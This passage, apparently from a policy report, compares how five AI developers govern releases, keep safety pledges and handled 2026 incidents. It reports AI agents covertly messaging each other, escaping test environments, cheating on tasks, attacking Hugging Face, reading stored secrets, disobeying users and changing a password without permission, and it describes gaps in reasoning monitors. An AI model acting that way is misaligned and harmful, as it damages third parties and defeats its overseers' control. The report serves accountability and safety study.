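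In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu may be just as careful, but anyone who trusted DeepMind because of Hassabis's views on safety now has to trust Kavukcuoglu instead.

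### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, controls more than 61% of the votes, according to a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. His control comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that the public buys carry one.

Meta (2026) reported in its annual proxy statement that its executives serve at the board's discretion and that 11 of its 12 directors are independent. The directors could therefore dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive. But every director stands for election each year, and he has enough votes to replace them all.

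The audit and privacy committee of Meta's board oversees whether products, including those that use generative AI, comply with the rules. A risk and strategy committee, which the board created in June 2025, weighs new initiatives against the company's risks. It met twice that year. Its members are three investors and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. These directors may be good at judging business risks, but they are poorly placed to challenge a researcher about safety test results.

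Two shareholder proposals at Meta failed in May 2026. One would have reduced Zuckerberg's power by giving every share one vote, and the other asked for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data for AI. Readers can estimate how the other shareholders voted from the vote counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), assuming that all 3.42 billion Class B votes at the meeting went against both proposals.

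| Proposal | Votes for | Votes against | Support without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 1.31 billion | 3.65 billion | About 85% |
| Report on AI data oversight | 0.50 billion | 4.45 billion | About 33% |

On this estimate, most ordinary shareholders wanted to end Zuckerberg's control but didn't want the report on AI. The proposal for that report was about data, not dangerous models, so the vote doesn't show what they think about catastrophic risk. Still, it suggests that Meta wouldn't necessarily become more careful if Zuckerberg lost control.

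Zuckerberg makes important release decisions himself. Fortune (2024) reports that he ended an internal debate in 2023 by deciding to release the Llama 2 model openly. In 2026 he faced a harder decision over Muse, an AI agent that can send emails, make purchases and book travel for its user. (Meta also calls one of its models Muse Spark, but the delay he later cited concerned the agent.)

Meta postponed Muse's release in April. Vishal Shah, a vice president, told Reuters that the company used the extra time to make Muse more secure and "hit the minimum bar" for releasing it to the public. In tests with employees, Muse had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy things from fraudulent websites. Meta released it on 8 September, although staff were still reporting serious flaws that week. In one case, an agent got around its restrictions and exposed someone's personal photos.

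A week later Zuckerberg used the delay to argue against calls for the whole industry to slow down. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's Telugu news report *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he wrote that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and that companies face significant liability for harm. Meta had therefore delayed Muse without waiting for anyone else, he wrote, "as part of our day-to-day work."

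The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* gives a less flattering account of how the delay ended. Three unnamed people said that Zuckerberg met two senior executives in August because a rival agent from a small start-up, Instinct, was becoming popular. He told them Muse was ready despite the risks. Both executives knew about safety concerns from recent tests, including a case in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta denies that pressure from Instinct caused the release and notes that it had delayed the product for months.

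Both accounts could be largely true. Meta waited several months in a market it badly wanted to lead, which is evidence that a company can hold back without anyone forcing it to. But Zuckerberg alone seems to have decided when to stop waiting, and nobody at Meta could have made him wait longer. Muse was also a fairly easy test of restraint, because most of its known faults hurt Meta's own customers, who can complain or leave.

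Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) that the company had not paused any AI work over safety by early September. He said it had instead increased its investment in safety and alignment.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its public benefit every year and to publish a report. Delaware's rules for PBCs are looser on both points.

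xAI ended this status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. xAI didn't announce the change, and a year later Fortune (2025) still listed it among the AI companies with public benefit status. So did Musk's own lawyers, in a court filing. Critics say that xAI never published any of the required reports.

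The status puts so few limits on directors that dropping it may have changed little inside the company. Outsiders lost more, because they might have learned something from an annual independent assessment of a company that otherwise had little duty to explain itself.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, whose stock market listing left power concentrated in his hands. Public shareholders would struggle to make him release a model he wanted to hold back, or to stop him from releasing one he shouldn't. Zuckerberg has similar freedom at Meta. Both men could resist investors far better than OpenAI's directors did in 2023, but nobody can make them use that power for safety.

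### Comparing the five companies

The table shows who can stop a release at each company, who can replace that person or body, and one decision that tested the arrangement.

| Company | Who can stop a release | Who can replace them | A decision that tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, or the foundation's safety committee | The foundation's board | The committee requested two delays and met no pushback |
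| Anthropic | Managers, or the board | The Trust, for four of seven directors | The company limited the release of Mythos Preview, though the trustees' influence is unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Managers | Alphabet's leadership | Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody, while he has most of the votes | Meta delayed Muse, then released it despite known flaws |
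| xAI | Musk | Nobody, in practice | xAI gave up its public benefit status |

Companies with and without a guardian have delayed products, and both kinds have dropped promises. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally a year after Google removed its pledge on weapons. A guardian therefore doesn't guarantee that a company keeps its promises, and a company can show some restraint without one.

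Anthropic refused to give the Department of War unrestricted use of its models, while Google, given a similar choice, agreed to almost everything, by Turner's account. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's trustees had anything to do with the refusal, so it may not be a point in favour of the company's structure. Its founders may have felt more strongly about the matter than Google's managers did, and they would probably have refused without a Trust.

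Any comparison of this kind has the same problem, because founders chose these structures for reasons related to how they meant to behave. Suppose that, whatever their company's structure, cautious founders hold back 3 in 10 risky models and other founders hold back 1 in 10. If only the cautious founders install guardians, companies with guardians will hold back risky models three times as often, even if the guardians do nothing.

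Five companies are also too few to rule out luck. If guardians made no difference and every order were equally likely, a safety ranking such as the AI Safety Index would still put OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two companies out of five. The companies differ in other ways too. Google and Meta can fund AI with advertising profits, so they can afford a delay more easily than OpenAI, which has large losses.

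DeepMind offers some limited evidence on whether founders' beliefs are enough without an independent structure, since its leaders wanted such a structure and didn't get it. If their beliefs had been enough, DeepMind's technology might have stayed out of weapons. But Hassabis put his name to Google's explanation for changing its principles, so he may have changed his mind about what responsible use meant, and an independent board might have done the same.

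A case in which a company's structure forced managers to act against their wishes would be much better evidence, because their own beliefs couldn't explain the result. OpenAI's restructuring comes closest. Its managers planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business but dropped the plan after two attorneys general intervened. xAI, which had never been a charity, gave up its public benefit status without attracting attention. OpenAI's legal form made the nonprofit's oversight harder to remove, mainly because it gave public officials a reason to get involved.

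That evidence is about keeping a guardian and doesn't show whether the guardian makes models safer. The two delays at OpenAI might help show this. If the committee made managers postpone planned releases, the structure changed what the company did. If the managers already had doubts and would have waited anyway, OpenAI did much the same as Meta did in April.

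## Whether published safety commitments hold when they cost something

A published promise is easier to judge than a delayed release because anyone can compare what the company promised with what it did.

### How a safety framework works

The most detailed promises are in the developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the rule for biological and chemical weapons works like this:

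1. The threshold is the point at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
2. Anthropic's staff test whether the model has reached the threshold, mostly with quick tests of its knowledge.
3. If it may have, the company must use classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and must protect the model's weights from theft.
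4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
5. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

Anthropic's directors and trustees normally learn of a safety decision after managers have made it. The exception is when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a direct say in the decision, which the Trust's power to elect directors does not. But managers write the report, so they have a lot of influence over how heavily it appears to depend on that argument.

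OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached either level and whether the safeguards are good enough.

Testing is the weakest part of these frameworks. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but more powerful models are out before the trials finish.

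### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing or delaying models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It could loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

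Anthropic's policy first became burdensome to follow in May 2025. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post written as the news came out, reported that evaluators had found that a new model, Claude Opus 4, might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Engineers had to build new classifiers into the company's products and keep their running costs low, and staff had to help customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the policy. He later led the effort to replace that version of the policy, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its benefits. The safeguards were a precaution, and more than nine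 months after the release, he wrote, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic had also made the promise easier to keep. On 14 May 2025, days before the release, it changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered theft of a model's weights by sophisticated employees. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as a minor revision. Karnofsky thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available. He is probably right, but the old rule would then have required Anthropic to delay the model.

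The next level would have been much harder to reach. Karnofsky writes that people generally took it to require protection against state-backed hackers, and that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. He saw no plausible way to reach it in time without pausing, potentially for years. Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason for no longer binding itself to pause is that careless rivals would set the pace during a pause, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Companies A and B had the same problem in the release game. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reports. The company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.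 Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise would apply if a single careless competitor were close behind. In the release game, Anthropic used to promise, with exceptions, to wait whatever its rival did, but its promise now applies only if the rival also waits or is far behind.

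Since April 2026 the policy has also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Amodei's promise in November to take as long as the company needs goes well beyond that permission.

Karnofsky's stronger argument is that the old rule distorted the tests it depended on. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced a pause with little public benefit, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. But on 10 February, two weeks before dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level AI researcher's job, while admitting that this capability was becoming hard to rule out and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

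Critics mostly accept that Anthropic was right to stop claiming it would pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting this in advance, but he objects that people relied on the promise and Anthropic benefited from that. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger once scolded a sceptic, saying the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were and never claimed that nobody would change them.

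Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had made a binding pledge. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise, and he replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics. Another commenter brought up the subject of money. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the company's very rich founders, and had pushed for the change for about a year. The policy requires the board to approve changes, but directors chosen by the Trust didn't become a majority of the board until April.

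The critics have the stronger argument. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but its employees used the pledge to reassure people who doubted that anyone should be building such models, and it gave much less assurance than those people thought. Even Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the best-known framework, doesn't believe that a policy like this would make any leading developer slow down significantly on its own. He also agrees with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies".

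### OpenAI's missing rule for Critical models

OpenAI last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, according to the September 2026 report by Not For Private Gain. The framework set out no safeguards for models at the Critical level because OpenAI intended to update it before any model reached that level. Until that update, the framework required OpenAI to stop developing any such model.

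OpenAI paused some of its training and testing as GPT-6 Astra approached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and on 18 August 2026 it promised new safeguards and a revised framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing Astra, which it had by then classified as Critical. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had still not published the revised framework when the release began.

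OpenAI protected Astra with isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption and extra monitoring. These safeguards may be good, but a company that chooses its safeguards after seeing the model, with a release date approaching, will be tempted to settle for whatever it can install in time. A framework is supposed to prevent this, and OpenAI had had 16 months to write the missing part of its own. OpenAI still deserves credit for classifying Astra as Critical at all, since it must have felt some of the pressure Karnofsky describes.

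In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches the Critical level | Stop further development | No such rule |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
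| Safety Advisory Group | Judges thresholds and safeguards | Has no such responsibility |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Loss of control over a model | Not a category | One of four risk categories |

The newer document, which OpenAI published under California law, is weaker on most points, though it covers loss of control. California can fine a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under that law, so every promise in the document carries legal risk, and company lawyers have a reason to promise less. Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its compliance document separate from its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

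### The Midas Project's accusations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of failing to keep even the narrower promises. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of the four categories. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Astra, known as system cards, contain no tiers.

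Anyone can confirm that by reading them. It is less clear whether it is illegal, because OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and the answer could depend on whether it had promised to publish them. The company told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said its approach was still based on the Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted the regulations. This doesn't explain the missing assessment of loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

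The group had made a similar accusation in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It argued that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could.

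OpenAI may have meant that from the start. But a company that writes a rule, runs the test and then interprets the rule will rarely conclude that it broke it. The accusations still rest on a campaign group's reading of the law, which no court has endorsed. If a court did agree, the maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, which OpenAI takes in every 13 minutes at its third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion.

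### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured as of that month.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured, and the company kept buying more. If its total computing power had tripled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the promised 20% would have fallen to 6.7% of the total after one year and 0.7% after three.

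Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team after he and Sutskever left, and said it would integrate the work into its other research.

The team no longer exists, and OpenAI has not published figures showing how much computing power the team's successors received. Both facts would weaken any argument from OpenAI that it still has until July 2027, when the four years end.

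OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage left, and its small Mission Alignment team in February 2026. A company can close a team without abandoning its work, and safety research may improve when every group takes part. But researchers scattered across a company lose their team's promised budget and the leader who could complain, as Leike did, if it didn't arrive.

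### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The deadline changed little for three of the leading developers, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta published one in February 2025, shortly before the deadline. xAI produced only a draft that month and promised a final version within three months. It missed that date too, as the Midas Project pointed out, and published the framework in August 2025. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had also signed. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged both to publish a full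 framework.

The companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it would be difficult to prove that any of them has broken this promise. But Anthropic's current policy fits the promise badly, because it lets the company go ahead despite a high level of risk, partly on the grounds that other developers' models are dangerous too.

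### The promises compared

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Outcome | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stricter safeguards for models that might help make biological weapons | Engineering work, blocked customers | Kept in May 2025, after narrowing the security standard | Anthropic announced both |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Possibly years of delay | Removed in February 2026, before any pause | Anthropic announced it |
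| Anthropic: test models every three months | Staff time | Missed by three days in 2024, then changed to six months | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Anthropic: report on the risk of sabotage by models stronger than Claude Opus 4.5 | Staff time, awkward publicity | Kept for Opus 4.6 | Anthropic published the report |
| OpenAI: set safeguards for Critical models before one exists | Work in advance, possible delay | Not kept for Astra | Campaigners compared the documents |
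| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power for safety research | Fewer computers for products | Apparently broken | Insiders told Fortune |
| OpenAI: give each new model risk tiers | Staff time, perhaps more safeguards | Disputed | The Midas Project read the system cards |
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework by February 2025 | Staff time | Kept by most leading developers, late by xAI | Anyone could check |

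Anthropic's stricter safeguards are the best example of a promise kept at a cost, but the company could sell the model once it had installed them. No company has yet held back a finished model for months to keep a promise in the table. The table may also make OpenAI look better than it should, because Anthropic publishes a list of its own lapses and changes, and a company that disclosed less would have fewer entries.

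### How much the AI Safety Index can show

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, tries to compare companies more systematically. For its Summer 2026 index it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, and averaged the areas to get an overall grade. The results for the five developers examined here were:

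| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | F |

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The experts thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They criticised the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

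Small differences between the grades mean little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Some indicators also measure agreement with campaigners more than safety, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe.

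The institute relies mainly on what companies disclose and acknowledges that it can't verify their claims. OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment because of its broad testing and work with outside testers. Weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, agents in one of OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face. The index helps identify which companies have published serious rules, but it can't establish whether they follow them.

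### Learning or retreat

A company is more likely to be correcting a rule than retreating from it if it makes the change before the rule constrains it, though this is only a rough test. Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security standard looks bad by this test because it came just as the standard was about to apply. Version 3.0 looks somewhat better because nothing had yet triggered a pause. Karnofsky wanted to act early because he thought a change at the last possible moment would send other companies a worse signal, but he also thought that moment might come fairly soon.

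When a company loosens a safety commitment after failing to meet it, the timing doesn't prove that it acted to avoid the cost, because companies often discover that a rule is bad by trying to follow it. Anthropic doubled the interval between its tests after failing to test within the old one, but its reason was sensible, since rushed tests can miss what a model is able to do.

What the company offers in exchange also matters. Version 3.0 introduced risk reports every three to six months, which must cover some models that only employees use. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it, largely because of the added transparency. They still worry that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work. The reports will help outsiders see what the company knows, but Anthropic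 could still release a model after frankly reporting that it is dangerous.

Karnofsky's point about distorted tests is the best argument that removing the pledge was a correction. If staff feel pressure to find a model safe because the alternative is a ruinous pause, removing the pause should make them more honest. But Anthropic could have kept the pledge and relieved that pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The risk was that the outsiders would one day make the company stop.

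## How developers handled the incidents of 2026

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity on its network to a test of its own AI agents, and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI probably had little to lose by stopping the test in June, so the decision is better evidence about its competence than about its motives.

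Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's decisions comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Two employees of the evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, who had spent six days at OpenAI, published their own findings the same day in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied what the agents did and agreed to leave out how OpenAI's staff responded. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they read date from 7 July or later.

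OpenAI is the only source for what its employees knew and decided. Its admissions are believable because companies rarely confess to mistakes they didn't make, but it may have made other mistakes that it didn't mention.

### From the first messages to the attack

The test measured whether a model could break into software. OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and kept the agents in an environment that was supposed to be closed. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, so agents kept working on tasks they couldn't solve and looked for ways to cheat.

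Agents had first left one another messages in May, during training. OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before and during the attack:

| Date | What staff knew | What they did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet | Did not make the leaders of incident response aware of the problem | Escalation |
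| 27 June | Agents in the hacking test were behind suspicious network activity | Advised that the run could continue | Authority |
| 5–7 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service, which crashed on 4 July | Repaired the service and resumed testing | Escalation and authority |
| 8–13 July | Nothing, by OpenAI's account | Nothing | Monitoring |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an attack | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected | Monitoring |
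| 19–20 July | Agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test, then recognised OpenAI's part in the attack | A quick way to stop a run |

A working safety organisation would have acted in May. A team that sees supposedly isolated agents talking to one another has found a fault in the environment, whatever the messages contain, and should tell someone who can stop the run. OpenAI's incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board in early July, about six weeks later.

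The delay may also have made the next model worse. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) compiles the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On 11 June the company began training a new, highly persistent model, which later led the attack. That model trained while agents could still leave messages and reach the internet. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of its training runs, and thinks this training probably made it easier for agents to come up with the same idea during the test.

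The decision on 27 June is the hardest to excuse. The responders had linked the activity to the hacking test and recognised that its agents were using an internal service as a message board. OpenAI doesn't identify who received their advice or who could have overruled it. After the attack, it promised to define which misbehaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who decides whether to stop. The people on call in June presumably had no clear rules on any of this, so they would have had to rely on their own judgement to justify interrupting their colleagues' work.

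OpenAI has since reversed that burden of proof for its most severe alerts. It now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

Agents often cheat on tests, and OpenAI says that all leading models do it, so someone on call may have taken the early signals for another routine case. The company admits only that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". The difficulty of recognising the signals at the time is a decent defence of the team that saw the first messages in May, but a weaker defence of the decision in June. The agents were taking a hacking test with their safeguards switched off, which is when unexplained network activity should cause the most concern.

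OpenAI handled the crash of 4 July well as a security problem. Responders took the damaged service offline on 5 July, cancelled the credentials the agents had been using, and reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

The repairs fixed the flaw the agents had used but did not address their habit of looking for flaws. A more cautious organisation would have waited to restart testing until someone could explain the behaviour. The responders had known about the message board since 27 June, but their leaders were still unaware of it when testing restarted.

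### Six days without noticing

Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and took part anyway. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because they thought an automatic scorer would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check.

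Almost anyone reading the agents' reasoning would have noticed the incident. When one agent found the others, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But OpenAI acknowledged, in a statement quoted in Not For Private Gain, that its programs for monitoring agents' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company had used them mostly on agents that write code for its staff.

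OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has checked this estimate, but it seems plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, after they had copied four of its private code repositories. According to *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, Centrum.cz's Czech summary of California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences.

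Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July, and then only because agents had started breaking into OpenAI's systems too. While investigating, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack, and from this OpenAI realised on 20 July that it was probably responsible. Hugging Face might have worked this out first, because the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation.

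The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin shutting down the test runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The company is now building a tool that would let responders stop every run of a given test at once.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it responded much faster. It blocked the test completely on 20 July, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and told the public on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack.

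The evidence that OpenAI also lacked staff is thinner. Its report dates the alerts to 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, which all fell on weekends, and 5 July was also part of the Independence Day holiday. OpenAI does not say how many people were on duty. Not For Private Gain adds that the company's head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack. This could mean that the team was overstretched. But the responders on 27 June understood much of what was happening and still let the run continue, so a larger team with the same rules might have done the same.

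Other readers of OpenAI's account also saw an organisational failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Security analysts quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said that questions about standards, controls and governance remained unanswered. OpenAI had limited its report to technical lessons and was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. It published a detailed history of what the agents did but very little about which managers made the decisions or why.

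### How quickly companies told the public

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day or so of recognising it, but was slower with other incidents. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) recounts how Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed. A few days later, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. He called this "the big issue" and said OpenAI wasn't alone.

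OpenAI had also learned in August that agents had accessed a Medicare portal, and reported this on 10 September. It then began to publish incident reports more regularly. The first six under a new disclosure framework came out on 17 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents searching American government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes the known damage as slight. Agents copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. At the Department of Education they found keys for accessing government data but collected only public information. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents apparently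 from OpenAI had also failed in an attempt to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this.

OpenAI reported four more incidents on 16 October. It rated two of them "critical", but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

The delay means that agents could do something OpenAI itself considers critical without anyone there noticing for a long time, as happened at Hugging Face. It doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI hid the incidents. The company had been reviewing its agents' past activity since July, and a thorough review will turn up old incidents.

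The public reports cover only part of what OpenAI has found. Those of 17 September and 16 October describe ten incidents in total. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The figures aren't directly comparable, since one incident can affect many organisations. Telling the victims first is also sensible, and some may not want publicity. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's incident reports would have a poor idea of how often its agents misbehaved.

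Other developers had similar failures. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so outsiders may have waited more than three months to hear about the earliest. Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Not For Private Gain explains that Anthropic and Meta had accidentally left models in environments that were not closed off, and calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

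Anthropic's and Meta's mistakes are less alarming about the models, which did not have to break out of anything, but they reflect at least as badly on the companies. It is easier to check that a test is cut off from the outside world before starting it than to anticipate an escape. A developer that monitored its tests closely should also have noticed when a model began working on a real organisation's systems.

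### When developers held back

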